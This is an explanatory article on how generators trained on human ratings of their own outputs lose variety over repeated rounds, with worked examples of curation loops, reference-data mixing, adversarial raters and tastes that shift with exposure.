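# Feedback loops when creative generators learn from ratings of their own outputs

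## How a generator comes to be trained on ratings of its own work

A generator is a model that produces images, music or text. Many developers improve their generators by showing people the outputs, asking which ones they prefer, and training the next version on the answers. People then rate that version's outputs, and developers use those ratings to train the one after it. This cycle is the rating loop, and each pass through it, in which developers collect ratings and then update the model, is a rating round. The training method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Most people have seen its results in chatbots, but it works in much the same way for other generators. *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) reports that developers used 300,000 human preferences to tune the text-to-music model MusicLM. For images, *Qwen-Image-2.0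 Technical Report* (2026) and *Wan-Image* (2026) both describe a stage of this kind after ordinary training.

Raters judge only the outputs they are shown, and those come from a generator that earlier ratings have already shaped. This raises the suspicion that a platform's pictures grow more alike from version to version, although nobody decided that they should. Several different mechanisms could produce that result, so it is worth examining the loop step by step.

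### From a prompt to the next version

Suppose a user of an image service types "a lighthouse at dusk". The service generates two pictures, shows them side by side and asks which is more beautiful, much as in the pre-release rating task that Midjourney's *Complete Tasks* describes. The generator starts each picture from random noise, so the same prompt gives a different result every time, and some results are much more likely than others. The generator may be able to produce a lighthouse in the style of a woodcut but do so only once in a hundred thousand attempts, so hardly any rater will ever see one.

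For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a public version of this service. Users wrote a prompt, saw two images, and picked one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the losing image with a new one, and the user chose again. The training set for their experiments contained 583,747 such judgements from 4,375 people.

What does a developer do with half a million choices? One route is to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a picture and returns a number for how much people will like it. The usual starting point, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every output has a hidden reward *r*, and that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the difference:

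P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If picture A's reward is 0.3 higher than picture B's, the formula gives A a 57% chance of winning. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Because the formula uses only the difference between rewards, the reward has no natural zero, so it can be used to rank two pictures of a lighthouse but not to determine whether either is good.

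Reward models predict people's choices only roughly. Kirstain and colleagues' model, PickScore, matched users' choices on unseen prompts 70.5% of the time, under a scoring rule that gave half credit for some ties. Human judges who had not written the prompts scored 68.0%, and random guessing scored 56.8%. The choice of rating pool also affects the images a generator makes. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) compared generators tuned with PickScore and with HPSv2, a reward model trained on a different collection of ratings. The PickScore version made more attractive images, but also more sexual or otherwise unsafe ones, even for innocuous prompts. The paper attributes the unsafe images to the many sexual or otherwise unsafe prompts in Kirstain and colleagues' data.

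In the other route, known as curation, the developer skips the reward model and trains the next version directly on the pictures that people picked. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a service that offers four pictures per prompt. The user enlarges one, and only the enlarged pictures enter a public dataset from which later generators can learn. The paper models the choice with an extension of Bradley-Terry, in which each picture's chance of selection is proportional to e^r. A generator trained this way gets only the chosen pictures, so it has no direct information about what people turned down.

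With a reward model, the update itself needs no people. The generator produces pictures, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring pictures more likely, over and over. Left alone, this process would push the generator towards whatever gets the highest number. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty that grows as the generator moves away from its starting point. They measure the movement by KL divergence, a standard quantity for how far one probability distribution has moved from another. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) writes out the ideal result of this compromise:

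new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/τ)

Here τ is the weight of the penalty, which the developer sets. For the two lighthouses, whose rewards differ by 0.3, an update with τ at 1 makes A about 1.35 times as common relative to B as it was before. With τ at 0.1, the factor is about 20. If the two pictures were equally common before that update, A becomes about 20 times as common as B, even though only 57 people in 100 prefer it. The ideal update only reweights what the generator could already make, so if the old probability of a woodcut was zero, it stays zero whatever the reward.

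The service then generates new pairs, and the process repeats. *Seedream 2.0* (2025), the report on a Chinese-English image generator, describes this repetition unusually clearly. The generator's developers tuned it with the existing reward model, had people rate the tuned generator's images, trained a new reward model that took account of the bad cases, tuned the generator again, and repeated the cycle.

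### Whose outputs the ratings describe

Ratings of pictures from the generator now being trained are on-policy data (reinforcement learning papers call the generator the "policy"). Ratings of anything else, such as photographs or pictures from last year's version or a competitor's model, are off-policy. In the running example, the pairs that the service shows today are on-policy until the next update, which changes the generator and so makes them off-policy.

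Most real collections mix the two. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that rated pairs may come from curated material or from snapshots of the model at different stages of training. The range of sources varies considerably between datasets. *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) criticises the early dataset behind the HPS reward model because all its images came from Stable Diffusion, and uses images from nine generators for its own dataset. *HPSv3* (2025) adds real photographs to the output of many models. Seedream 2.0's developers also collected ratings across versions and models.

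On-policy ratings identify faults that the current generator actually has. Off-policy ratings train the reward model on pictures the current generator seldom makes, which widens coverage, the extent to which the rated outputs include the kinds of output the next generator could produce. Neither fully replaces the other. Wan-Image's developers found that a reward model's accuracy on held-out ratings did not reliably predict how well it steered training, and they built a separate test from more varied sources. Distribution shift is a likely reason, because held-out pictures come from the same pool as the reward model's training pictures, while the generator soon produces different kinds of pictures as it trains.

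### Three ways to end up with the same lighthouse

Imagine that after five versions nearly all of the service's lighthouses stand in golden evening light.

Perhaps raters chose pictures with golden light slightly more often than others in every round. Each version of the generator starts from what the last round favoured, so this small advantage compounds. That happens even if raters see every sort of picture and their tastes never change. Ferbach and colleagues prove that when a generator is repeatedly retrained only on picked outputs, the spread of reward among its outputs shrinks to zero.

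Raters may also have seen too little variety. If nobody rated woodcuts, the reward model still scores them, but it extrapolates the score from other pictures. If the score is too low, the generator stops making woodcuts even though no rater disliked them. If the score is too high, the generator learns to raise a score that no longer tracks what people want, which is called overoptimisation. Missing ratings can cause these problems in a single round of training, without any compounding, even if raters would have loved woodcuts.

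The remaining possibility is that the raters changed. Someone who looks at golden lighthouses for a year may come to think good pictures look like that, or may get sick of them. A deployed model that changes people's tastes has one kind of performative effect (the other is a change in the data). This doesn't require retraining, because a generator that stays the same for years could still shift its audience's tastes. Ferbach and colleagues keep the reward function fixed, so their theorem is not evidence for or against such a shift.

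In all these cases, the service's logs would show golden light taking a growing share of the winning pictures, so telling the explanations apart requires an experiment. If the service adds woodcuts to the pairs and they win, the earlier ratings had a gap. The service can also show the first version's pairs to people who have used the service since. If they choose differently from the original raters, and the two groups are comparable, changed taste becomes a plausible explanation. The remedy depends on the explanation, since showing raters unusual pictures fills gaps in coverage but does little about a majority that really does prefer golden light.

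### House style, variety and how to measure it

A generator's house style is the recognisable look or manner it gives its outputs when the prompt does not ask for one. Midjourney calls something close to this "default aesthetics". Narrowing is a drop, from one version of a generator to the next, in the variety of outputs it produces for the same prompts.

A strong house style and a lack of variety can occur separately, though people often treat them as the same thing. A generator with a strong house style might give every image golden light and still produce a hundred different lighthouses, with different towers, coasts, weather and camera angles. Another generator might have very little variety but no style anyone could name, because it answers "lighthouse" with virtually the same woodcut every time and "cat" with virtually the same watercolour.

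The simplest measure of variety is the average distance between the embeddings of all pairs of pictures in a batch generated from a single prompt. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a picture so that similar pictures get similar lists. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, point out a weakness in such averages. If a large batch divides evenly into kinds that have nothing in common, the average dissimilarity is 0.5 with two kinds, 0.75 with four, and about 0.88 with eight. If a generator lost four of its eight kinds, its score would therefore fall by only a seventh.

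Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 embedding-based measures on datasets whose diversity they controlled. They varied one component at a time: how many categories a dataset had, how evenly the items fell into them, or how far apart the categories lay. They advise against average pairwise distance, the most common measure in the literature. It did fairly well on simulated points, but its agreement with the true diversity ranking fell by about half on Wikipedia sentences. They tested no images, and the result for sentences shifted when they changed the embedding model, so for pictures the advice is only a warning. They also found that an embedding built to register writing style could not detect variety of topic. The converse is a likely risk when measuring house style in pictures, where an embedding that mostly registers subject matter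 could miss a convergence in lighting or finish.

Friedman and Dieng's alternative, the Vendi score, estimates the effective number of distinct outputs. One fills a table with the similarity of every pair among *n* outputs, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical, and divides the table by *n*. Its eigenvalues λ are then non-negative and add up to one, so one can treat them as shares, and the score is

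VS = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

Ten identical pictures score 1, and ten with nothing in common score 10. A batch with 90 pictures of one kind and 10 of a completely different kind scores about 1.4, because the rare kind adds little. If a batch goes from eight equally common kinds to four, the score halves.

The number still depends on choices made in the analysis. *One Tool, One Taste* (2026) measured 73 websites with a variant that gives common designs more weight and got 12.0 (95% interval 9.1 to 15.0). When the analysis covered only the top of each page, the figure rose as high as 16.3. A difference of one or two points between versions of a generator would mean little in a sample of that size.

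### Asking people, and what to compare

People are bad at judging variety in general, which makes human judgement an unreliable check on it. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) showed raters two sets of images, built so that the more diverse set was known for a particular attribute, and asked which was more diverse. When the question did not mention the attribute, raters were right 30.0% of the time with sets of four images and 26.7% with sets of eight, which is about chance given the available answers. Naming the attribute, such as "material" for chairs, raised accuracy to 82.5% with sets of four and 53.3% with sets of eight. Asking raters to count the distinct materials before answering raised accuracy with sets of eight to 77.9%.

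With that procedure they compared five image generators on 86 pairs of concept and attribute, such as apples and their colour, and collected 24,591 judgements from 20 people. The Vendi score matched the raters' choice of set about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and about 80% of the time when the raters' counts differed by more than four. An automatic score of this sort should therefore detect a collapse in variety, but it could easily miss a slow decline in which each version is only a little less varied than the last.

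What any of these measures shows depends on which outputs are compared. To measure variety within one model, compare many outputs for one prompt. Comparing two versions of a model requires the same prompts and the same measure for both. It also requires distinguishing a loss of variety from a change in style, since version six may be as varied as version five but around a different look. Similarity between companies' models has to be measured separately. Suppose two generators each have a Vendi score of 2 for "lighthouse". If both make the same two kinds of picture, their pooled outputs also score 2. If they have nothing in common, the pool scores 4. Each model is equally narrow in both cases, but someone who uses both models has twice the choice in the second.

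Albuquerque and colleagues found more variety in newer models overall. Google's Imagen 3 was one of the two best, while the older Imagen 2.5 was not significantly better than any rival. This is evidence against the idea that every new version is less varied than the last. It is weak evidence about the rating loop, though, because successive models differ in much besides their ratings, and because pictures can vary more in one respect, such as the colour of apples, while staying the same in another, such as lighting. The study also did not measure how closely one company's pictures resemble another's.

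## What repeated selection does to variety when tastes stay fixed

Ferbach and colleagues built the mathematical model of this feedback loop that later theory starts from. It assumes that people's tastes never change, that raters choose honestly, and that each version of a generator learns perfectly from the pictures people picked from the version before. In the model, people come to like the outputs more and more equally, and the less-liked kinds disappear, even when preferences are mild. How fast this happens and whether one style or several remain depend on details that differ a lot between platforms.

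### One round of picking

In the model, the generator makes K pictures and a user picks one according to the extended Bradley-Terry rule, also called Luce's choice rule. The probability of picking a given picture is e^r for that picture divided by the sum of e^r over all K pictures. The next version of the generator reproduces exactly the mix of styles among the picked pictures.

In an invented example, a service's generator answers the prompt "a lighthouse at dusk" with a glossy picture 40% of the time, a painterly one 35% and a sketch 25%. Their rewards are 0.5, 0.2 and 0, respectively. These preferences are mild, since glossy pictures beat painterly ones in only 57% of pairs and beat sketches in 62%.

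The picks are easiest to work out when K is large. About 40% of the K pictures are then glossy, and each carries a weight of e^0.5. The sum of all the weights is close to K times the average weight, because chance variation evens out in a large sample. K cancels, which leaves

new share = old share × e^r / (average e^r over the generator's outputs)

The average weight at the start is 1.34. Glossy pictures have a weight of 1.65, so their share grows from 40% to 49.3%. Painterly pictures have a weight of 1.22, so their share shrinks, even though people prefer them to sketches. A style's share grows only if people like it more than the average current output, and that average rises every round.

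Real services show two or four pictures at a time, so shares change more slowly than the large-K formula predicts. With two pictures (K = 2), a style's new share is its old share times twice its chance of beating a randomly drawn rival. A glossy picture wins 55.7% of its contests (many of its rivals are glossy too), so its share reaches 44.5% after one round instead of the large-K figure of 49.3%. Whatever the rewards, no style's share can grow by more than a factor of K in one round. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) bounds the error of the large-K formula by a quantity that shrinks like √(log K / K), which is still about 0.6 at K = 4, so the formula is only a rough guide for a service that shows four pictures.

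The table gives each style's share in per cent. The last two rows show the shares when the mix includes reference data, meaning material from outside the loop, whose styles are in their starting shares.

| | Glossy | Painterly | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40.0 | 35.0 | 25.0 |
| Large K, 1 round | 49.3 | 32.0 | 18.7 |
| Large K, 5 rounds | 80.2 | 15.7 | 4.1 |
| Large K, 10 rounds | 95.4 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
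| K = 2, 1 round | 44.5 | 33.8 | 21.7 |
| K = 2, 5 rounds | 62.6 | 26.5 | 10.9 |
| K = 2, 10 rounds | 80.4 | 15.9 | 3.7 |
| Large K, half reference data, long run | 49.2 | 31.2 | 19.5 |
| Large K, one-tenth reference data, long run | 82.2 | 11.9 | 5.9 |

So a 57% preference can turn into a 95% share in ten rounds. With pairs, the loop takes about ten rounds to get where the large-K loop gets in five.

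### Why many mild rounds equal one aggressive update

Each round multiplies a style's share by e^r again, and dividing by the average only rescales the shares so that they add up to one. After t rounds, therefore,

share after t rounds ∝ starting share × e^(t·r)

Ferbach and colleagues point out that t rounds of selection match one ideal KL-penalised update, with its factor of e^(r/τ), when τ = 1/t. Ten rounds, for example, produce the same generator as a single update with τ = 0.1. This equivalence is surprising because a developer who only curates never computes a reward or sets a penalty.

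One round of picking is equivalent to an update with τ = 1, which is fairly cautious. But the penalty in each round applies to movement away from the previous version, not the original, so nothing keeps the generator close to where it started.

The same reasoning applies to developers who do train with a reward model. If they restart from the original generator each round, with the same rewards and the same τ, they get the same result every time. If they start from the latest version and penalise only movement away from that version, the effective penalty after t rounds is τ/t. Readers can therefore infer little about long-run drift from a stated penalty unless they also know which version it is measured from.

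### What the theorems guarantee

The equivalence is exact only in the large-K limit, but Ferbach and colleagues' main results hold for any K of at least 2. Write r* for the highest reward among the outputs that the first version can make. Then in each round

next average of e^r ≥ current average + ((K − 1)/K) × Var(e^r) / e^(r*)

where Var is the variance across the generator's current outputs. The guaranteed gain is large when people like some outputs much more than others, and it disappears when they like them all equally. In the lighthouse example with large K, the mean reward climbs from 0.27 to 0.43 after five rounds and 0.49 after ten, with a ceiling of 0.5. The average can never pass the ceiling, so the gains have to dwindle, and the variance of the reward has to shrink to zero with them.

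They also find that if the first version has a positive chance of producing the best-liked outputs, the loop converges to producing only those outputs, in the same relative proportions as the first version did.

The loop can still end with more than one style, because it removes only variation in how much people like the outputs, and equally liked pictures can differ in every other respect. If the glossy lighthouses came in golden light and blue light at a ratio of three to one, and people liked both equally, the ratio would never change. Ferbach and colleagues used this in a small demonstration with eight clusters of points in place of pictures. They gave every point within a set distance of one cluster's centre the same reward, so that the generator would settle on that region without shrinking to a single point.

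Exact ties between styles are rare, but near-ties behave much like ties over a realistic number of versions. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) states that in a loop trained only on picks, any item that people prefer even slightly eventually dominates. This is right in the limit, but getting close to the limit can take a very long time. When two styles start out equally common, a reward gap of 0.3 grows into a 20-fold lead in about ten large-K rounds, but a gap of 0.01 needs about 300. No platform is likely to run 300 rounds with unchanged tastes, so the theory predicts that, in practice, styles people clearly like less will disappear and close contenders will survive.

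Which style would win in the very long run is also rather arbitrary. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) prove in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* that without reference data, the end state is unstable under small changes in the rewards. If one style has a reward of 0.50 and another 0.49, the first eventually makes up all of the output, but a shift of 0.02 in the second's favor reverses the outcome.

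### Mixing in reference data

Now let the developer take a fraction α of each training set from a fixed reference collection, such as human-made pictures or outputs saved from the first version. In the large-K limit the update becomes

new share = α × reference share + (1 − α) × old share × e^r / (average e^r)

With α at one half and the starting shares as the reference, the lighthouse service no longer collapses. It settles at about 49% glossy, 31% painterly and 20% sketches, close to where the loop without reference data stands after one round. The shares then hold steady because the reference data replaces the sketches lost to selection. Selection reduces sketches from 19.5% to about 14% of the picks. The picks make up half the training set, so they contribute 7 points, and the reference half adds another 12.5, which brings sketches back to 19.5%.

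Zhao and colleagues derive the general formula for this resting point:

final share = α × reference share / (1 − (1 − α) × e^r / c)

Here c is the average of e^r in the final mix. They prove that in the large-K limit the loop converges to this mix for any positive α, if the best-liked outputs have a positive share of the reference data and the rewards are bounded. The mix is also stable. At α = ½, two styles with equal starting shares and rewards of 0.50 and 0.49 would settle at shares within half a percentage point of each other.

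For small K, the proofs require much more reference data. Zhao and colleagues prove convergence only when α exceeds (K − 1)/K, which means more than half reference data for pairs and more than three quarters for sets of four. Ferbach and colleagues need the same condition to bound the generator's KL divergence from the reference. Nobody has shown that these guarantees fail below the threshold, and Zhao and colleagues leave the question open. The threshold may well be a by-product of the method of proof, since the large-K case has none.

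A weaker guarantee follows directly from the update and needs no threshold. Every kind of output keeps at least α times its reference share, whatever the rewards and K. When half the data is reference data, sketches never fall below 12.5% of the lighthouses. When a tenth is, the minimum is 2.5%, and in the example sketches settle at about 6% while glossy pictures make up 82%.

Reference data preserves variety but lowers the mean reward, which settles at 0.31 with half reference data and at 0.43 with a tenth, and approaches 0.50 with none. *Co-Evolving Human Preferences* poses the resulting design problem of how to choose the reference collection and its weight together to keep a given level of diversity at the lowest cost of collecting data. The collection also has to come from outside the loop, which is getting harder to ensure. Ferbach and colleagues note that LAION-5B, a large dataset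 of pictures gathered from the web, already contains generated images.

### Retraining on small photographs

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, such as frogs and ships. They first trained a generator on the collection's 50,000 training images. In each round, the generator made 50,000 pictures, and a simulated K-way choice kept 2,500 of them for retraining. Instead of human ratings, the simulation used rewards from an image classifier that labels 92.4% of test photographs correctly.

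In one experiment, the reward was five times the classifier's probability that a picture showed a plane. Over ten rounds, the average reward rose steadily and planes came to dominate the output, as the theorem predicts. But the simulated preference was far stronger than any in the lighthouse example: a picture given a probability of 1 would beat one given a probability of 0 in more than 99% of pairs. The experiment therefore confirms the direction of the effect but doesn't show how quickly it would occur with ordinary human preferences.

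Falahati and colleagues repeated this set-up and measured the collapse. With a single preference, the entropy of the class shares ended at 0.032, against a maximum of 2.303 for ten equal classes. Taking the exponential, as the Vendi score does, gives an effective number of 1.03 classes, and more than 99% of the pictures must have belonged to one class. Variety within classes was also low, at 0.05 on their measure, compared with 0.72 in a run that gave two opposed preferences equal weight.

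That last result needs an explanation, because the theorem allows planes with equal rewards to coexist. One possibility is that the classifier assigns typical planes higher confidence, which gives them slightly higher rewards. Another is that retraining on 2,500 pictures loses variety that a perfect learner would keep. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

In another experiment, Ferbach and colleagues rewarded the classifier's confidence in whichever class it scored highest, so the reward was not designed to favour any class. The class shares still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. Human ratings could produce a house style in a similar way. Raters who care only about sharpness would still push a generator towards glossy pictures if those tend to look sharper.

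The individual pictures did not get obviously worse. Precision, which measures how closely individual generated pictures resemble real ones, went up. Ferbach and colleagues also tracked the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a standard measure of how far a set of generated pictures lies from a set of real ones, which is higher when quality is poor or variety is missing. FID rose sharply in both experiments, which they attributed mostly to the lopsided class shares. A platform that checks only how good each picture looks could therefore miss the loss of variety.

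They then repeated the confidence experiment with two-thirds real photographs and one-third picks in each training set. The classes stayed roughly even, and the reward rose for a while before levelling off. This agrees with the mathematics, but two-thirds is a large share of real data, and the experiment does not show how little would have been enough. Three repeats of the confidence experiment agreed closely, but most of the published curves come from single runs because 20 rounds took about 22 hours on one graphics processor.

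Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, ran a similar loop with a diffusion model. They kept 25,000 of every 50,000 pictures and set rewards for the ten classes, from 10 for planes and 9 for cars down to 1 for trucks. When the choices were honest, the share of planes grew from round to round. The average reward after the first round was 6.36, compared with 5.5 for an even mix of classes. Keeping half of the pictures is gentler selection than keeping one in twenty, because no class can more than double its share in a round. A version with the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 moved in the same direction. Wei and Zhang report no significant loss of image quality, but they judged this by looking at samples and give no numerical score.

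### When some raters are saboteurs

Wei and Zhang were mainly interested in what happens when a rival platform pays people to pick badly. They model the picks as a mixture, with a fraction φ coming from saboteurs who have their own reward function. Whether the average reward for honest users still rises depends on the covariance between the two groups' rewards across the generator's current outputs. It does if the saboteurs tend to favour the same outputs as honest users, but if they favour what honest users dislike, the average reward is no longer guaranteed to rise and may fall or fluctuate.

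In the experiments, the saboteurs flipped the recorded winner in 20% of pairs. When they flipped pairs at random, the average reward rose slightly at first and then fluctuated, with large differences between runs. When an algorithm chose the pairs to do the most damage, the reward fell round after round, and the generator eventually made mostly the classes that users liked least, such as horses and ships.

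A fifth of the labels can outweigh the rest because a reward model trained on the altered labels picked the pictures, and well-placed flips could distort its ranking of all of them. After one round, the targeted attacks left the average reward between 5.47 and 5.65, which roughly cancelled the gain from honest picking but did not yet push the generator much below an even mix.

When Wei and Zhang mixed real photographs into the training sets, the class shares moved back towards those of the real collection, but not towards what users preferred. Reference data restores the variety of the collection it comes from, but it contains no information about users' tastes.

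These results also show that a loop concentrates on a few kinds of picture whether or not its ratings are corrupted. A platform's generator converging on a style is therefore weak evidence that people like that style.

### How much rests on the assumptions

The model falsely assumes that all raters share one reward. Zhao and colleagues relax this by adding random variation in taste to every choice, and the loop still collapses. In the large-K limit, the winner is the style with the highest average of e^r across raters, which may not be the style with the highest average reward. Suppose everyone gives glossy pictures a reward of 0.5, for a weight of 1.65, while half the raters give neon pictures 1.4 and the other half give them −0.6. Neon has a lower average reward, 0.4, but it takes over because the exponential favors strong enthusiasm over mild approval, giving neon a higher average weight,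 2.30. This result depends on tastes varying independently from picture to picture. Lasting groups of raters with opposed tastes can preserve several styles.

The public may also share curation with the model's owner. In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025) study a loop in which the owner filters the outputs and the public then decides which of them circulate. They prove that when choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, no such scheme can simultaneously preserve diversity, give both parties equal influence and remove dependence on the starting point. A platform that wants variety must therefore accept unequal influence or a result that depends on its starting point.

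The assumption of perfect fitting matters because real training sets are finite, and rare styles can drop out of them by chance. After 15 large-K rounds, sketches make up 0.03% of the lighthouses, so a training set of 2,500 picks would contain fewer than one on average. A style with no training examples may be gone for good, even though in the formula a style with a tiny share can always recover if tastes turn in its favour. Imperfect fitting can also have the opposite effect, since a briefly trained version may retain tendencies of its predecessor that the picks no longer support. Wei and Zhang acknowledge that their theory assumes every update reaches the best possible fit.

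The CIFAR-10 generators worked without prompts, which makes the collapse look more dramatic than it would on an image service. Someone who asks for a frog compares pictures of frogs, so pictures of planes cannot displace them. With a stable set of prompts, the theory applies to each prompt separately, and the range of images for each prompt narrows. If users who miss the sketches start asking for "a pencil sketch of a lighthouse", their choices train the generator on that prompt and may have little effect on what it produces for "a lighthouse". The default style could then keep narrowing while users could still get every style by naming it, though neither experiment tested this.

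Training on picks alone is the least realistic assumption, since developers usually have other data. The effect of that data depends on its source. Unpicked outputs of the current generator only slow the loop. If they make up half of the training set, glossy pictures reach about 45% after one large-K round instead of 49%, but they still eventually make up all of the output, because the share of any style that people like more than average keeps growing. The loop can settle on a variety of styles only if the training set includes material whose mix of styles stays fixed while the generator changes.

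## When exposure changes what raters like

When tastes are fixed, a style can take over only if people like it at least slightly better than its rivals. But if people come to like what they often see, a style that happened to be common can become the favourite, and the ratings will then seem to justify its dominance. The mathematics of this process is fairly well developed, but there is much less evidence that it happens to people who rate pictures.

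### Models that change their own training data

Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" in 2020 for cases in which a deployed model changes the data its developers will next train it on. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, give the example of a bank that charges a loan applicant more interest because a model predicts default. The higher payments then make default more likely. The theory represents such effects with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the data that result from using a model with parameters θ. The model's average loss on those data is its performative risk.

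A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data its own use produces gives the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk when each is evaluated on the data its own use would produce. A stable model isn't necessarily optimal, because retraining takes the current data as given and ignores how a different model would have changed them.

A small invented example shows the difference between a stable prediction and an optimal one. An image service predicts the chance θ that a user will choose a golden lighthouse over a blue one, and it shows more golden pictures when θ is higher. Exposure changes people's tastes, so the true chance becomes 0.4 + 0.4θ. A prediction of two thirds is stable because the true chance is then also two thirds. Its mean squared error is 0.22, counting gold as 1 and blue as 0. A prediction of 1 is optimal, with an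 error of 0.20, because 80% of people then choose gold and the prediction is wrong only about the other 20%. But it isn't stable, since retraining would change it to 0.8, then to 0.72, and eventually to two thirds. The optimal prediction has a lower error because it makes people more predictable, which may not be good for them.

In the example, each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable prediction by 0.4. The standard convergence results follow the same logic. According to *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026), they cover smooth losses with a single well-defined minimum, and they require the data to respond only weakly to the model's parameters relative to the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from the best fit. If the data respond too strongly, each retraining can overshoot and the model may never settle.

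Hardt shows that retraining can also work when the model's influence is strong. He assumes that people's average response is a fixed part plus *b* times the model's prediction. With squared loss, retraining converges when *b* is between −1 and 1, and a penalty of weight δ on large predictions widens this range to between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. In his example, clicks depend 90% on how prominently a platform ranks an item and 10% on its quality, yet repeated retraining ends up ranking items by quality. Quality affects the clicks in every round, while the starting model's influence shrinks by a tenth per round, so about a tenth of the original error is left after 22 rounds.

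This is encouraging for reward models, but it requires that some part of people's taste be immune to exposure and that every kind of output keep appearing in the rated data. A rating loop threatens the second condition because the generator stops making rare styles. Even an accurate reward model would not preserve variety, since repeated selection for a fixed preference causes the collapse in the fixed-taste theorems.

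Raters' tastes also carry over from one rating round to the next, even when the generator is updated. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the framework that suits this case, in which the new data depend on both the deployed model and the previous state of the data.

### Tastes that follow the output

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* adds changing tastes to the curation loop. Each output has a list of features, such as how glossy or painterly it is, and raters have a preference vector that weights each feature. An output's reward is the weighted sum of its features. Picking and retraining work as they do with fixed tastes, except that the rewards are multiplied by a sharpness setting. The higher the setting, the more strongly raters favour higher-reward outputs. After each update, the raters'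 preference vector moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the average features of the retrained generator's outputs.

Suppose a generator makes 55% glossy lighthouses and 45% painterly ones. The styles have no features in common (their feature vectors are orthogonal), so each style's reward is simply its own weight. Raters start out indifferent, with weights of 0.5 and 0.5. Sharpness is 1, K is large, and tastes move halfway to the current mix after each update. The shares follow the same large-K formula as before, with each style's current weight as its reward, and the weights follow

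new weight = ½ × old weight + ½ × new share

In the first round, the raters are indifferent, so the mix stays at 55 to 45. But seeing that mix shifts their weights to 0.525 for glossy and 0.475 for painterly. In the second round, this gap raises the glossy share to 56.2%, which widens the gap further. The table shows the glossy share in per cent and how often raters would choose a glossy picture over a painterly one.

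| | Glossy share, large K | Glossy wins in pairs, large K | Glossy share, K = 2 | Glossy share, large K, raters first favour painterly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 55.0 | 50.0 | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| Round 1 | 55.0 | 51.2 | 55.0 | 52.5 |
| Round 2 | 56.2 | 52.2 | 55.6 | 51.9 |
| Round 5 | 65.6 | 56.1 | 59.5 | 53.6 |
| Round 10 | 94.8 | 68.7 | 73.2 | 67.7 |

By round ten, glossy pictures make up 95% of the output and raters choose them in 69% of pairs, although nobody preferred them at first. If the starting shares had been reversed, painterly pictures would have won in the same way. A platform that looked only at the latest ratings would correctly conclude that its users like glossy pictures, but it couldn't tell that they would have liked painterly ones just as much with a different starting version.

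In the last column, raters begin with weights of 0.45 for glossy and 0.55 for painterly. The glossy share falls for two rounds, but exposure then erodes the preference for painterly, and glossy still comes to dominate. With starting weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the preference is strong enough to make painterly the majority before the preference fades, and painterly dominates instead. The outcome therefore depends on both the generator's starting mix and the raters' starting tastes.

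In the language of performative prediction, these loops have many stable points. *Co-Evolving Human Preferences* proves that without reference data, any single output can be an equilibrium, in which the generator makes nothing else and raters prefer that output's features. The paper also proves that the loop moves to that equilibrium if it starts close enough. For the two lighthouse styles, this result applies only if one style already makes up more than 87.5% of the output and raters already strongly prefer it. The calculation above shows that a much smaller lead can be enough in a simple case, but no general theorem gives the minimum.

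### How much reference data restores a single outcome

The paper proves that, with enough reference data, the generator and the raters settle into the same equilibrium wherever they start. The proof covers every possible set of features and every K, so it has to allow for the worst case. At a sharpness of 1, its condition requires more than 99.7% of each training set to be reference data, so a platform that met it would barely be training on ratings.

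The lighthouse example needs far less reference data. Near an even split, once raters' tastes have adjusted to the mix, one large-K round turns a lead of 2 percentage points into a lead of about 3. If a fraction α of the training set is reference data, with equal numbers of glossy and painterly pictures, the lead after mixing is 3 × (1 − α) points. This is smaller than the original 2 points when α is above one third.

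When half the data is reference data, the glossy style loses its initial lead and the two styles end up level. With only a tenth, whichever style gets ahead settles at about 91%. Any positive amount of reference data gives a single end state in the large-K limit if tastes are fixed. If tastes follow the output, a small amount still preserves both styles, but an early lead can decide which one dominates.

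### What the simulated raters did

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* tests the model on CIFAR-10. In each of 20 rounds, the generator made 10,000 pictures, simulated raters picked 5,000 of them, and the generator trained further on those picks, either alone or mixed with real photographs. When the raters initially preferred only planes, planes rose from about 10% of the output to more than 95%. When they initially preferred only cats, cats came to dominate instead. When real photographs made up 90% of each training set, the output stayed close to an even mix in both cases. When they made up half, planes levelled off at around 50% of the output.

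These results provide little evidence about changing tastes, because most of the experiments in effect tested a strong, nearly fixed preference. The preference vector moved only 1% of the way towards the output in each round, so after 20 rounds the original preference still had about 82% of its weight. The paper attributes the differences between these runs to the amount of reference data, since tastes evolved similarly in all of them.

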